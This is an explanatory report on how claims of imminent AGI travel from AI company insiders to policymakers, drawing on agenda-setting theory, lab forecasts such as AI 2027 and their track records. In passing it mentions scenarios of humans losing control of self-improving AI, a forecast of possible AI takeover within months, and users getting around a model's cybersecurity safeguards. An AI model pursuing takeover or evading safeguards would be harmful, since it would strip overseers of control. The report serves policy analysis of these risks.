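# How claims of imminent AGI travel from AI labs to policymakers

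## What imminent-AGI claims are, and how issues reach a government's agenda

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An imminent-AGI claim is a statement that such a system will exist within a few years. Many of these claims come from people who work at, or recently left, the companies building the most capable AI, and some of these people also talk to ministers, legislators and civil servants. Political scientists have spent four decades studying how issues gain or fail to gain governments' attention, and their work can help trace how these claims reach policymakers.

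Definitions of AGI vary. Some people count only work done at a computer, while others include physical labour. Some require AI to match an average worker, and others an expert. Two engineers can therefore agree on exactly what machines will do in 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI will exist by then, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster defines AGI. Superintelligence is a higher standard than AGI and means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything.

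A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, and it should be expressed as a spread of probabilities over dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, a 50% chance within seven and an 80% chance within twenty. From that same forecast, a newspaper could fairly report that the person thinks AGI may be two years away, that they expect it in seven years, or that they see a one-in-five chance of it taking more than twenty.

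A lab insider is a current or recent executive, researcher or other employee of a company building the most capable AI. The term covers people who know very different things. One may be testing an unreleased model, another may work in the press office, and a third may have left a year ago and have less current knowledge.

### Four claims in one warning

Warnings about AGI tend to arrive as a package. Unpacked, it usually holds four claims:

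1. AGI is near.
2. AI systems will soon carry out AI research with little human help.
3. The result may be catastrophic.
4. Governments must act now.

None of these claims entails the next, though each may seem to support it. Someone can expect AGI within three years and still doubt that AI research will soon be fully automated. Most intellectual work is not frontier research, and a system might match the typical accountant or programmer but still need people to choose which experiments are worth running. Experiments also take computing power and time, and a more capable researcher does not automatically get more of either.

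The claim that automated research would lead to catastrophe depends on further premises. Progress would have to speed up greatly instead of running into diminishing returns, and then people would have to lose control of the resulting systems, or someone would have to use them to cause large-scale harm. Someone who rejects those premises may welcome automated research because they expect it to bring enormous benefits to medicine.

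Believing that catastrophe is possible also doesn't settle what a government should do, or when. Someone can think the danger is real and still hold that a law written today would regulate the wrong thing, or would slow careful developers without restraining careless ones. The call for action rests on a judgement about the drawbacks of acting, what officials are able to do and the risks of waiting, which a forecast of AI capability doesn't provide. People can also call for action without accepting the other three claims. Many want AI laws because of harms that existing systems cause, whatever they think about AGI.

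Treating these claims as one can lead an official to overestimate the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within five years, automated research a 50% chance if AGI arrives, and catastrophe a 10% chance if both happen. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 3%. An official who hears only the first claim, stated confidently, may take the chance of catastrophe to be 60%. But most people would refuse to board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing, and an official who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could similarly conclude that the state should act.

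Insiders also know more about some of these claims than about others. A researcher who has watched an unreleased model work has evidence that outsiders lack about how near AGI is and about the automation of research. The same researcher's claims about catastrophe rest on some evidence and a good deal of argument, and outsiders can assess the argument themselves. Working at an AI company gives someone no particular authority on what governments should do, and officials will often know more about that.

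### Two agendas and a garbage can

The government agenda is the set of subjects to which officials are paying serious attention at a given time, so a claim can reach a minister without its subject reaching the agenda. The decision agenda is the shorter list of subjects up for a decision, such as a bill with a scheduled vote. Adoption is a further step. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses the word only for the point at which one of several competing ideas formally becomes public policy. A legislative hearing on superintelligence is therefore good evidence that the subject is on the government agenda, but poor evidence that a decision is coming.

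The best-known account of how subjects get onto government agendas is the multiple streams framework, which comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government by the political scientist John Kingdon. The framework starts from the premise that officials have time for only a few of the many problems they could attend to. Officials also face uncertainty and ambiguity, which Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) distinguish in *Multiple streams analysis*. Uncertainty is a lack of information, while ambiguity is the existence of several ways to understand the same issue, which more information cannot remove. Their example is tobacco, which over five decades has been seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful but legal product that people are free to use, and as the cause of an epidemic. AGI is at least as ambiguous, because the same forecast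 can be understood as news about employment, military rivalry, investment or human survival.

Kingdon built on an earlier, cruder theory, the "garbage can model" of how organisations choose, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen proposed in 1972. They thought that in many organisations people throw problems, pet solutions and occasions for choice into the same can, and the outcome depends on what happened to be in there together. The can includes "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". In the textbook picture, by contrast, managers notice a problem, staff work out the options, and managers pick the best one. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, list what Kingdon's successors took from the model: ambiguity, shortage of time, participants who do not quite know what they want, a poor grasp of how the organisation turns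 effort into results, people who drift in and out of decisions, and the independence of the streams. Scholars have paid most attention to the last of these, which also matters most here because it means that a solution can exist for years before anyone in power recognises the problem it will eventually solve.

### Problems, policies and politics

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials, or people around them, think need to be dealt with. Many bad conditions never come to be seen this way. A draft guide to research with the framework, by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *From policy theory to application*, describes the three ways a condition comes to officials' notice.

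One route is an indicator, a regular measurement such as an unemployment rate. The change matters more than the level. Cairney and Zahariadis point out that 10% unemployment draws little notice in a country that always has it, but a great deal in a country used to 6%. Another route is a focusing event, which is sudden and visible and draws attention to a problem, such as a plane crash or an oil spill. Size and repetition matter, so five crashes of the same type of aircraft raise a suspicion that one small crash does not. Even a large event may fade from attention unless it confirms a worry that Kingdon described as "already in the back of people's minds". The last route is feedback, which is news about how existing policies are doing, from formal evaluations or from complaints inside the bureaucracy.

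Each of these routes needs someone to persuade officials that the condition is a public problem. Researchers call this person a problem broker.

A forecast of AGI fits awkwardly into the problem stream. It describes something that has not happened, so there is no damage to point to, no failed programme to evaluate and no worsening official statistic. People who want officials to take the forecast seriously have to substitute test scores that rise steeply enough to serve as an indicator, or an incident with an existing system that can represent worse ones to come.

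The policy stream consists of the proposals that specialists develop and discuss. Kingdon compared it to a primeval soup, in which ideas float about, collide and combine, and most die out. The specialists are civil servants, legislative staff, academics, consultants and interest-group analysts, few of them known to the public. They circulate papers, give testimony, draft bills that don't pass and meet informally, and in doing so they slowly get one another used to an idea, which Kingdon called softening up. A proposal survives if it could work technically, if it fits the specialists' values, if its cost is tolerable, and if the public and elected politicians might plausibly accept it. These tests favour cheap ideas and ideas that officials can carry out under existing law, without a new statute.

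The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised interests, and turnover in government through elections and new appointments. Kingdon used "national mood" to mean the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it, which can differ from what polls find. Politicians sometimes misjudge it. The draft guide cites a study by Zohlnhöfer of German labour market reform in which the key actors did so.

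A policy window is a short period in which advocates can push a problem or a proposal onto the decision agenda. Some windows are predictable, like an annual budget or an election, and others follow a disaster. Coupling means joining a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment while the window is open. It usually requires a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in getting a policy adopted. Kingdon compared policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for the big wave. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone uses them.

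### The London congestion charge

The fee for driving into central London at busy times shows how these parts work together. The condition was slow traffic, which Londoners had endured for decades, and average speeds were an indicator of it. The proposal was also old. A panel led by Reuben Smeed had reported to the British government on road pricing in 1964, and economists had kept refining the idea, but ministers were wary of motorists and did not act on it. The politics changed in 2000, when London got an elected mayor with the legal power to charge drivers. Ken Livingstone, who won the first election, had included a charge in his programme, and it began in February 2003.

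In 2000, a new office of mayor came with the power to decide on road pricing, and the mayor wanted to use it. Traffic and the economics of road pricing had changed little in the preceding years. Without a worked-out scheme already available, the mayor might well have spent the whole term commissioning one.

The case also raises some difficulty for the theory. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a 2013 study by Dudley which found that Livingstone was active in every stream, since he held the office, helped to define the problem, and promoted the well-established solution. According to Herweg and colleagues, he even tied his re-election to the scheme's success. When one person does all of this, the independence of the streams starts to look like an assumption made for the analyst's convenience. A study of schools policy in Texas ran into the same difficulty, since the people who raised the problems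 also offered the solutions. Something similar may hold for AI, where the companies that supply the forecasts also employ staff to draft proposals.

### Federal AI strategy, 2016 to 2020

Researchers have seldom applied the framework to technology policy. An exception is Schiff (2023), *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, which used it to study what the US federal government wrote about AI from 2016 to 2020. The government had gathered its key strategic documents on AI.gov. Schiff coded 63 of the 66 from that period, about 2,300 pages in total, leaving out one duplicate and two that barely discussed AI. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs with the problems, solutions, focusing events, indicators and general ways of framing the issue that each one contained.

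He then sorted most of the labels by type of technology policy. "Traditional" items concerned economic growth, the skilled workforce, technical progress and rivalry between states. "Transformative" items concerned social and ethical aims such as fairness or human rights. A hybrid category covered subjects such as privacy, safety and trust, which often appeared in the documents as a means to faster adoption.

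Ethics appeared as a frame in 57 of the 63 documents, close behind innovation with 59 and well ahead of geopolitics with 37. But innovation was the most-used frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in 4. Ethics tended to appear in introductions and mission statements and less often in recommendations. Four traditional solutions made up 53% of all the solutions that Schiff coded: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training. The most common "problem" was the need to realise the benefits of AI.

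The results for the problem stream are the most relevant to warnings. In the documents, 84% of the indicators and nearly 96% of the focusing events were traditional. The documents hardly mentioned scandals that the press had covered, such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars, or the well-publicised fears of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

The 96% does not itself measure neglect of warnings like Hawking's, because Schiff classed "expert concerns" as traditional events in his codebook. He observed the absence of such warnings separately, from reading the texts. Schiff also used "focusing event" more loosely than Thomas Birkland, the leading scholar of the subject, who reserves it for events that are sudden, fairly rare, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. A computer's victory at a board game could count for Schiff but would not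 for Birkland. The codebook has no category for AGI. The nearest is value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Schiff grouped it with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable populations, and the five together accounted for around 16% of the problems mentioned.

Schiff draws mostly on the policy stream to explain why so much talk of ethics yielded so few proposals. Sweeping reforms fell outside what American policymakers found acceptable, and for many ethical aims nobody had a workable technique. In 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards institute reported wide agreement that AI standards should cover ethical considerations, but no clear idea of how to write them. Agencies also interpret general principles within their own remits, so a road safety regulator can address vehicle safety but has no instrument for inequality. Schiff calls these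 explanations provisional, and allows that the advocates may simply have lacked skill or that the political balance may have been against them.

The study's wider use is limited because one person did all the coding and almost all the documents come from the executive branch. It therefore leaves out hearings, lobbying and private meetings, where one would expect to find insiders. The study is best taken as a baseline showing that, as late as 2020, the federal government's AI strategy papers contained almost no trace of the warnings about advanced AI that famous people had been making for years.

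### The complaint that the framework explains everything

Critics have long suspected that the multiple streams framework can account for any outcome. An analyst can attribute a law's passage to an open window, a ready proposal and a clever entrepreneur, or its failure to a window that was too small or clumsy coupling. The political scientist Paul Sabatier was among those who objected that policy windows are never properly specified. In after-the-fact accounts, they seem to appear whenever the explanation needs one. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to the framework, concede that its users have not fully explained how anyone knows that a window has opened.

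Loose use of the framework has made this worse. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or the standard chapters on the framework, but only 334 applied it in earnest. An earlier review had concluded that researchers often used the same terms but defined them differently. Most applications are also case studies, and many start from a change that has already happened, so they leave out cases where no change followed.

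To answer the charge that the framework yields no falsifiable hypotheses, Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer produced a systematic set for parliamentary systems in 2015. The central hypothesis, as Zohlnhöfer and Herweg restate it in *Alive and Kicking at 40*, is that a change of agenda becomes more likely if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change.

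The draft guide is useful because it defines "ready" and "open" by things a researcher can look for. The problem stream is ready when an indicator, event or feedback has drawn attention to a condition and a broker has got officials to accept it as a problem. The policy stream is ready when at least one proposal passes the tests of survival. The politics stream needs only a key politician, such as the responsible minister, who actively backs the proposal and will try to assemble a majority. A window opens when the government or parliament changes hands, when the national mood shifts, or when politicians come to think a problem could lose them the next election. The guide also recommends looking for windows that opened and led to nothing, which keeps researchers from interviewing only people whose proposals succeeded.

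A researcher can now check most of these conditions before the outcome is known. But a claim that an outcome is "more likely" is about many cases, so no single case can refute it. Hindsight can also still influence a researcher's judgement of whether a politician feels endangered. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg accept that some scholars will keep using the framework to tell stories, but add that these scholars can no longer blame a lack of tools. Because AGI cases are few and recent, it is sensible to use the framework to form definite expectations and to say beforehand what would count against them.

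### Three predictions

If officials have no proposal ready to adopt when they hear a warning, they are likely to move on to the next subject, because attention shifts quickly and serious proposals take years to develop. Cairney and Zahariadis go further and suggest that attention may last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. Evidence against this would be officials keeping imminent AGI high on the government agenda for a long stretch with no proposal in hand, or designing a measure from scratch and passing it before interest moved on. Hearings and speeches alone would not settle the matter, because they show only attention.

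**A proposal prepared beforehand has the advantage.** When a policy window opens, most measures that reach the decision agenda should be ones that specialists drafted, discussed and watered down before the event that opened it. The prediction holds if the text of a law on advanced AI descends from papers and failed bills older than the warning that supposedly inspired it. But softening up makes proposals milder and cheaper as well as readier, so a prepared measure may win because it requires little. A more informative test would compare a prepared proposal with a new one that requires about as much.

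**A hostile politics stream blocks the other two.** A recognised problem and a finished proposal should not lead to action if the people who control the decision are opposed. The hostility has to be established before the outcome, or the argument becomes circular. Evidence for it can come from party control, public commitments, veto threats or the declared positions of powerful interest groups. A strong law that passed over such opposition would be evidence against the prediction. So would inaction by a friendly government with a ready bill and an alarmed public, because something other than hostility would be blocking the law. The block also applies to only one place at a time. Advocates who find one level of government closed to them can try another, which political scientists call venue shopping, and in a federal country state politics may differ a good deal from national politics.

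## What lab insiders predict, and how their predictions have fared

How much attention officials should give to imminent AGI depends partly on how good the forecasts are. The best-known forecasts describe different events, and only some include a probability.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made one of the shortest-range predictions in June 2026. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI's scaling laws had held for over a decade, and that if they "continue for only a year or two longer, we are likely to get" what he calls powerful AI, or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That points to some time between mid-2027 and mid-2028 if the scaling laws continue to hold, but Amodei gave no probability that they will. Powerful AI is also a higher standard than what most people mean by AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, quotes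 Amodei's definition as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, by contrast, defines AGI as any system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting at OpenAI before resigning, now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave an "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that AI companies will have automated the whole process of AI research, not only the coding. This differs from a forecast of AGI, because a company might automate its own research with systems that still handle a sales call or a tax appeal badly. Either outcome would be consistent with a single 50% forecast, so it would take a long run of such forecasts to tell whether Kokotajlo's odds are accurate.

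In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI's goal was to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he added that the company might fail to meet these goals. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of a system with all of a human's cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024, said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away. All three statements predate most of the progress of 2026.

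### How forecasters arrive at a date

A scaling law is a measured relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a review for RAND Europe, reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Together these raise "effective compute" roughly 15-fold a year. But the published laws mostly concern how accurately a model predicts unseen text, and none specifies how much effective compute it takes to make a competent lawyer or head of research. Amodei's forecast needs that further step, which rests on judgement.

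Many forecasters therefore extrapolate a measure closer to actual work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this "time horizon" at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and 6.5-fold if it doubles every 135 days.

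The forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon AI would need before a company could do without human programmers. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

Forecasters also model a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI sooner. Insiders can also draw on what they have seen of unreleased models and their company's plans for the next ones.

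### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025) combines these methods in a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The story's first milestone is a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the story, these coders then speed up research until AI surpasses human researchers too. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder will arrive. One extends METR's trend. The other estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for the gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing the job.

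The title *AI 2027* is easy to misread, and in November 2025 its authors added a note about it. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because AGI can't arrive in the past but might be many decades away, so the range of possible dates has a long tail of late ones. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, recalls that the story's dates were close to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, but that his median had moved later by the time they published, which left the scenario faster than his own median forecast.

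In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and at learning from the results, until a "superhuman AI researcher" makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself. Each advance makes the AI better at research, but good ideas also get harder to find, so each advance takes more research effort than the one before. If the AI's gains in research ability outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last. Otherwise, the acceleration fades until the company gets more computing power.

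The April update was the first of three revisions in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) followed in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) in November.

| Date | Milestone | Forecast | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model median 2027 to 2028; Lifland's own median 2030 | | AI Futures Project |
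| December 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model median 2032 | 3 to 5 years later | AI Futures Project |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | About 1.5 years earlier | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | Slightly earlier | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: probably during 2027 | Earlier; Kokotajlo had given 50% before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |

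In December the forecasters moved their forecasts later, mostly because they changed how they modelled AI's contribution to research and less because of events in the world. In April they moved them earlier because METR's trend had steepened and coding agents had improved faster than expected.

In August they added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2x, that the part above 1x doubles every five months, and that at 20x a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. To reach 20x, the part above 1x must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028.

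The predicted date depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's staff had estimated in an April survey that AI gave them an average uplift of 4x, and with that number the same calculation gives autumn 2027. A METR study had found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2x gives spring 2029, over a year and a half later than the date based on the staff's own impression.

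The November revision followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is a reason to suspect that the model's ranges were too narrow, though one surprise doesn't refute it. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Like the August figures, these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they don't allow for the policies that Lifland and colleagues want.

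Between January and November 2026, the group's forecast moved from the early 2030s to 2027, even though the November milestone is harder to reach. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) helps to explain the swings. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing just one, which governs whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032, but that estimate dates from February, before the evidence that moved the other forecasts.

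### Predictions that have come due

None of these forecasts of AGI or automated research has reached its date yet, but many smaller predictions have. The table draws on three collections. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest public predictions". Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Todd compared several groups of forecasters, including himself, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

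| Prediction | Outcome | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by late 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Hit | AI Forecast Ledger |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
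| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| *AI 2027*: leading company's annualised revenue is $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Todd |

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, without specifying whose code. That was wrong for programming in general. But Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI produced "most of the code" at the AI companies, and in September Kokotajlo told the senators that it produced almost all of it. The forecast therefore came true for those companies about a year late at most. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. AI's share of the code is a poor measure of its share of the work, since people still decide what the code should do and check it.

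The Ledger's overall score, one hit in five settled forecasts, doesn't measure insiders' accuracy. Highly publicized predictions tend to be extreme, five is a very small sample, and the remaining miss is an old claim that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Altman also hedged his statement with "may", so whether it missed is a matter of opinion.

Self-grading has the opposite weakness. Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded in February 2026 that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they later estimated 75%, then 70% to 90%. They also disclosed that a graph of time horizons they had shared in 2025 contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the erroneous curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model they had intended.

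Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the result. He counts two of his own formal forecasts as misses, and both predicted much slower progress than occurred. All three collections cover at most a few years of mostly measurable progress. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether benchmark scores lead to AGI. Todd notes that, as most forecasters had expected, AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

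### Outside experts and forecasting panels

Lab leaders have mostly predicted recent progress in AI's abilities better than outsiders have. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were slightly too optimistic over eighteen months. AI researchers were too cautious, and superforecasters, people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were more cautious still. On the LEAP panel, which collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public, most respondents expected METR's stricter time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. The largest error was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September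 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

In the most quoted survey on the sceptical side, from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. In March 2025, Salvaggio cited the result to argue that most researchers do not think AGI is imminent. But the question did not specify a date, so a respondent could expect a new method to yield AGI within three years and still answer "very unlikely". The answers also depend on what counts as a current approach, and developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that work.

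In a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey about the world of 2035, foreign policy specialists regarded the future of frontier AI as highly uncertain (*CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). More than half of the AI researchers in another 2026 survey want to slow or stop frontier development, though this is a view about policy rather than a forecast (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

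RAND Europe's December 2025 review is the best recent summary of AGI timelines from outside the labs. In it, Negele and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and find 2030 to 2040 plausible, "or potentially earlier". That same month, a combined forecast from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

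Older surveys mainly show how much the wording of the question matters. In 2023, AI academics gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of occupations. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view. Forecasts have also changed quickly. In 2020 Metaculus forecasters put AGI about 50 years away, and by late 2024 their median was 2031.

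### The certainty trough

The people closest to a technology may be less confident in it than some people further away, because they see its flaws best. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced the knowledge about a missile's accuracy had doubts about it. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used that knowledge had far fewer. People hostile to the programme or attached to a rival weapon also had more doubts than these users. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the work.

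Applied to AI, this would put the researchers who train models on the near side, executives, investors and policy staff in the trough, and the industry's critics on the far side. The critics fit this pattern well enough, but it is less clear that the researchers do. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2026 that many researchers had longer timelines than the most bullish company staff, which is consistent with MacKenzie's account. But they also reported that some AI company researchers they respected were "doubling down" and expected automated research sooner than Kokotajlo's group did. Those researchers are closer to the work than Kokotajlo's group, yet more confident that it will succeed soon.

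Someone can also have a median of 2028 and very little confidence in it, so a fair test would compare the width of people's ranges by job. In the August forecasts, Kokotajlo, the former insider, put 80% of the probability between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, spread the same 80% from June 2027 to October 2070. That difference would fit the theory if Kokotajlo belongs in the trough, as someone convinced of the technology's power who no longer builds it, but two people are a very small sample.

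Research on climate modelling also casts doubt on the theory. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found that the people who built climate models were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the models' shortcomings. People who spend years on a system can come to believe in it. Working closely on AI is therefore weak evidence that someone's forecasts are cautious, and officials shouldn't assume that a researcher has allowed for more doubt than an executive.

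### Private knowledge and a like-minded workforce

Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than it might seem. As Salvaggio points out, few students would train for a career building something they thought impossible or undesirable, so surveys of the field mostly miss people with those views. Insiders also work together and read the same internal results, and they have motives for stating a short timeline or for keeping quiet about one.

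Kokotajlo and colleagues fairly reply that if nobody at the AI companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it wasn't coming, so it must be some evidence that a few people there do expect it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often insiders would say AGI was near even if it were far off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of a lab's researchers would say AGI was near if it were, and 60% would say so even if it weren't, because the lab hires people who already believe it is. One researcher's statement would then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raise an official's estimate from 20% to about 27%. Hearing the same from ten more researchers at that lab would add little, because they rely on the same evidence and may be making the same mistake.

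Insiders' private knowledge is more useful when it takes the form of data. Negele and colleagues warn of strong selection and incentive effects, but acknowledge that lab leaders have an unusually good view of coming models and have anticipated past jumps comparatively well. METR's report on Anthropic supports them. After METR published its estimate of how fast the company was moving, people who had studied the question for years changed their minds within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had once argued for a gradual takeoff, now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, though many others remained sceptical.

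The company evidently knew something that informed outsiders did not. But it was about the current speed of research, and insiders have no comparable knowledge of 2030. The outsiders' new forecasts are also less independent of insiders than they look. One of the methods that Lifland and colleagues used in November extrapolates Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks, and another extrapolates the speed-up that AI company staff report for themselves.

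## What insiders gain and lose by saying AGI is near

Executives, employees and former employees who say that AGI is three years away have very different amounts at stake. Some profit if people believe them, and others risk their jobs or savings by speaking at all.

### Executives

Company leaders have the most to gain. Investors who expect AGI soon will pay more for part of a company that might build it, and will accept larger losses in the meantime. Engineers with several job offers may pick the company that seems closest to AGI. Officials who believe the claim want to meet the people making it, and executives can then argue for the rules they want on exports, data centres or safety testing. A leader who turns out to be right also gains a reputation for foresight.

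Executives run risks too. A leader who calls the company's product dangerous may turn the public against it, and gives future plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about the danger. Officials may also believe the warning and restrict the product. In June 2026 the US government used export control law to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

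Executives can tell investors something different from what they tell the public. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must submit to the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. The company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely ones. The warning is therefore weak evidence of what executives believe. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played the danger down and wanted to sound as normal as possible.

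### Employees and people who have left

Employees usually hold shares or options, so they also gain when investors are excited about AGI. Those who state alarming beliefs can lose their jobs and unvested shares, but they don't always. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with a departing colleague that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this within a decade above 10%.

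Employees are much less free to publish evidence, such as an unreleased model's test results or an internal plan. This may be one reason so many insiders' warnings contain little detail. Jacob Coxon, the colleague whom Hubinger backed, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", in a post that drew over 150 million views in two days. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon gave no documents, specific examples or proposals. Confidentiality could explain the missing documents, but it would not have stopped Coxon from proposing a law.

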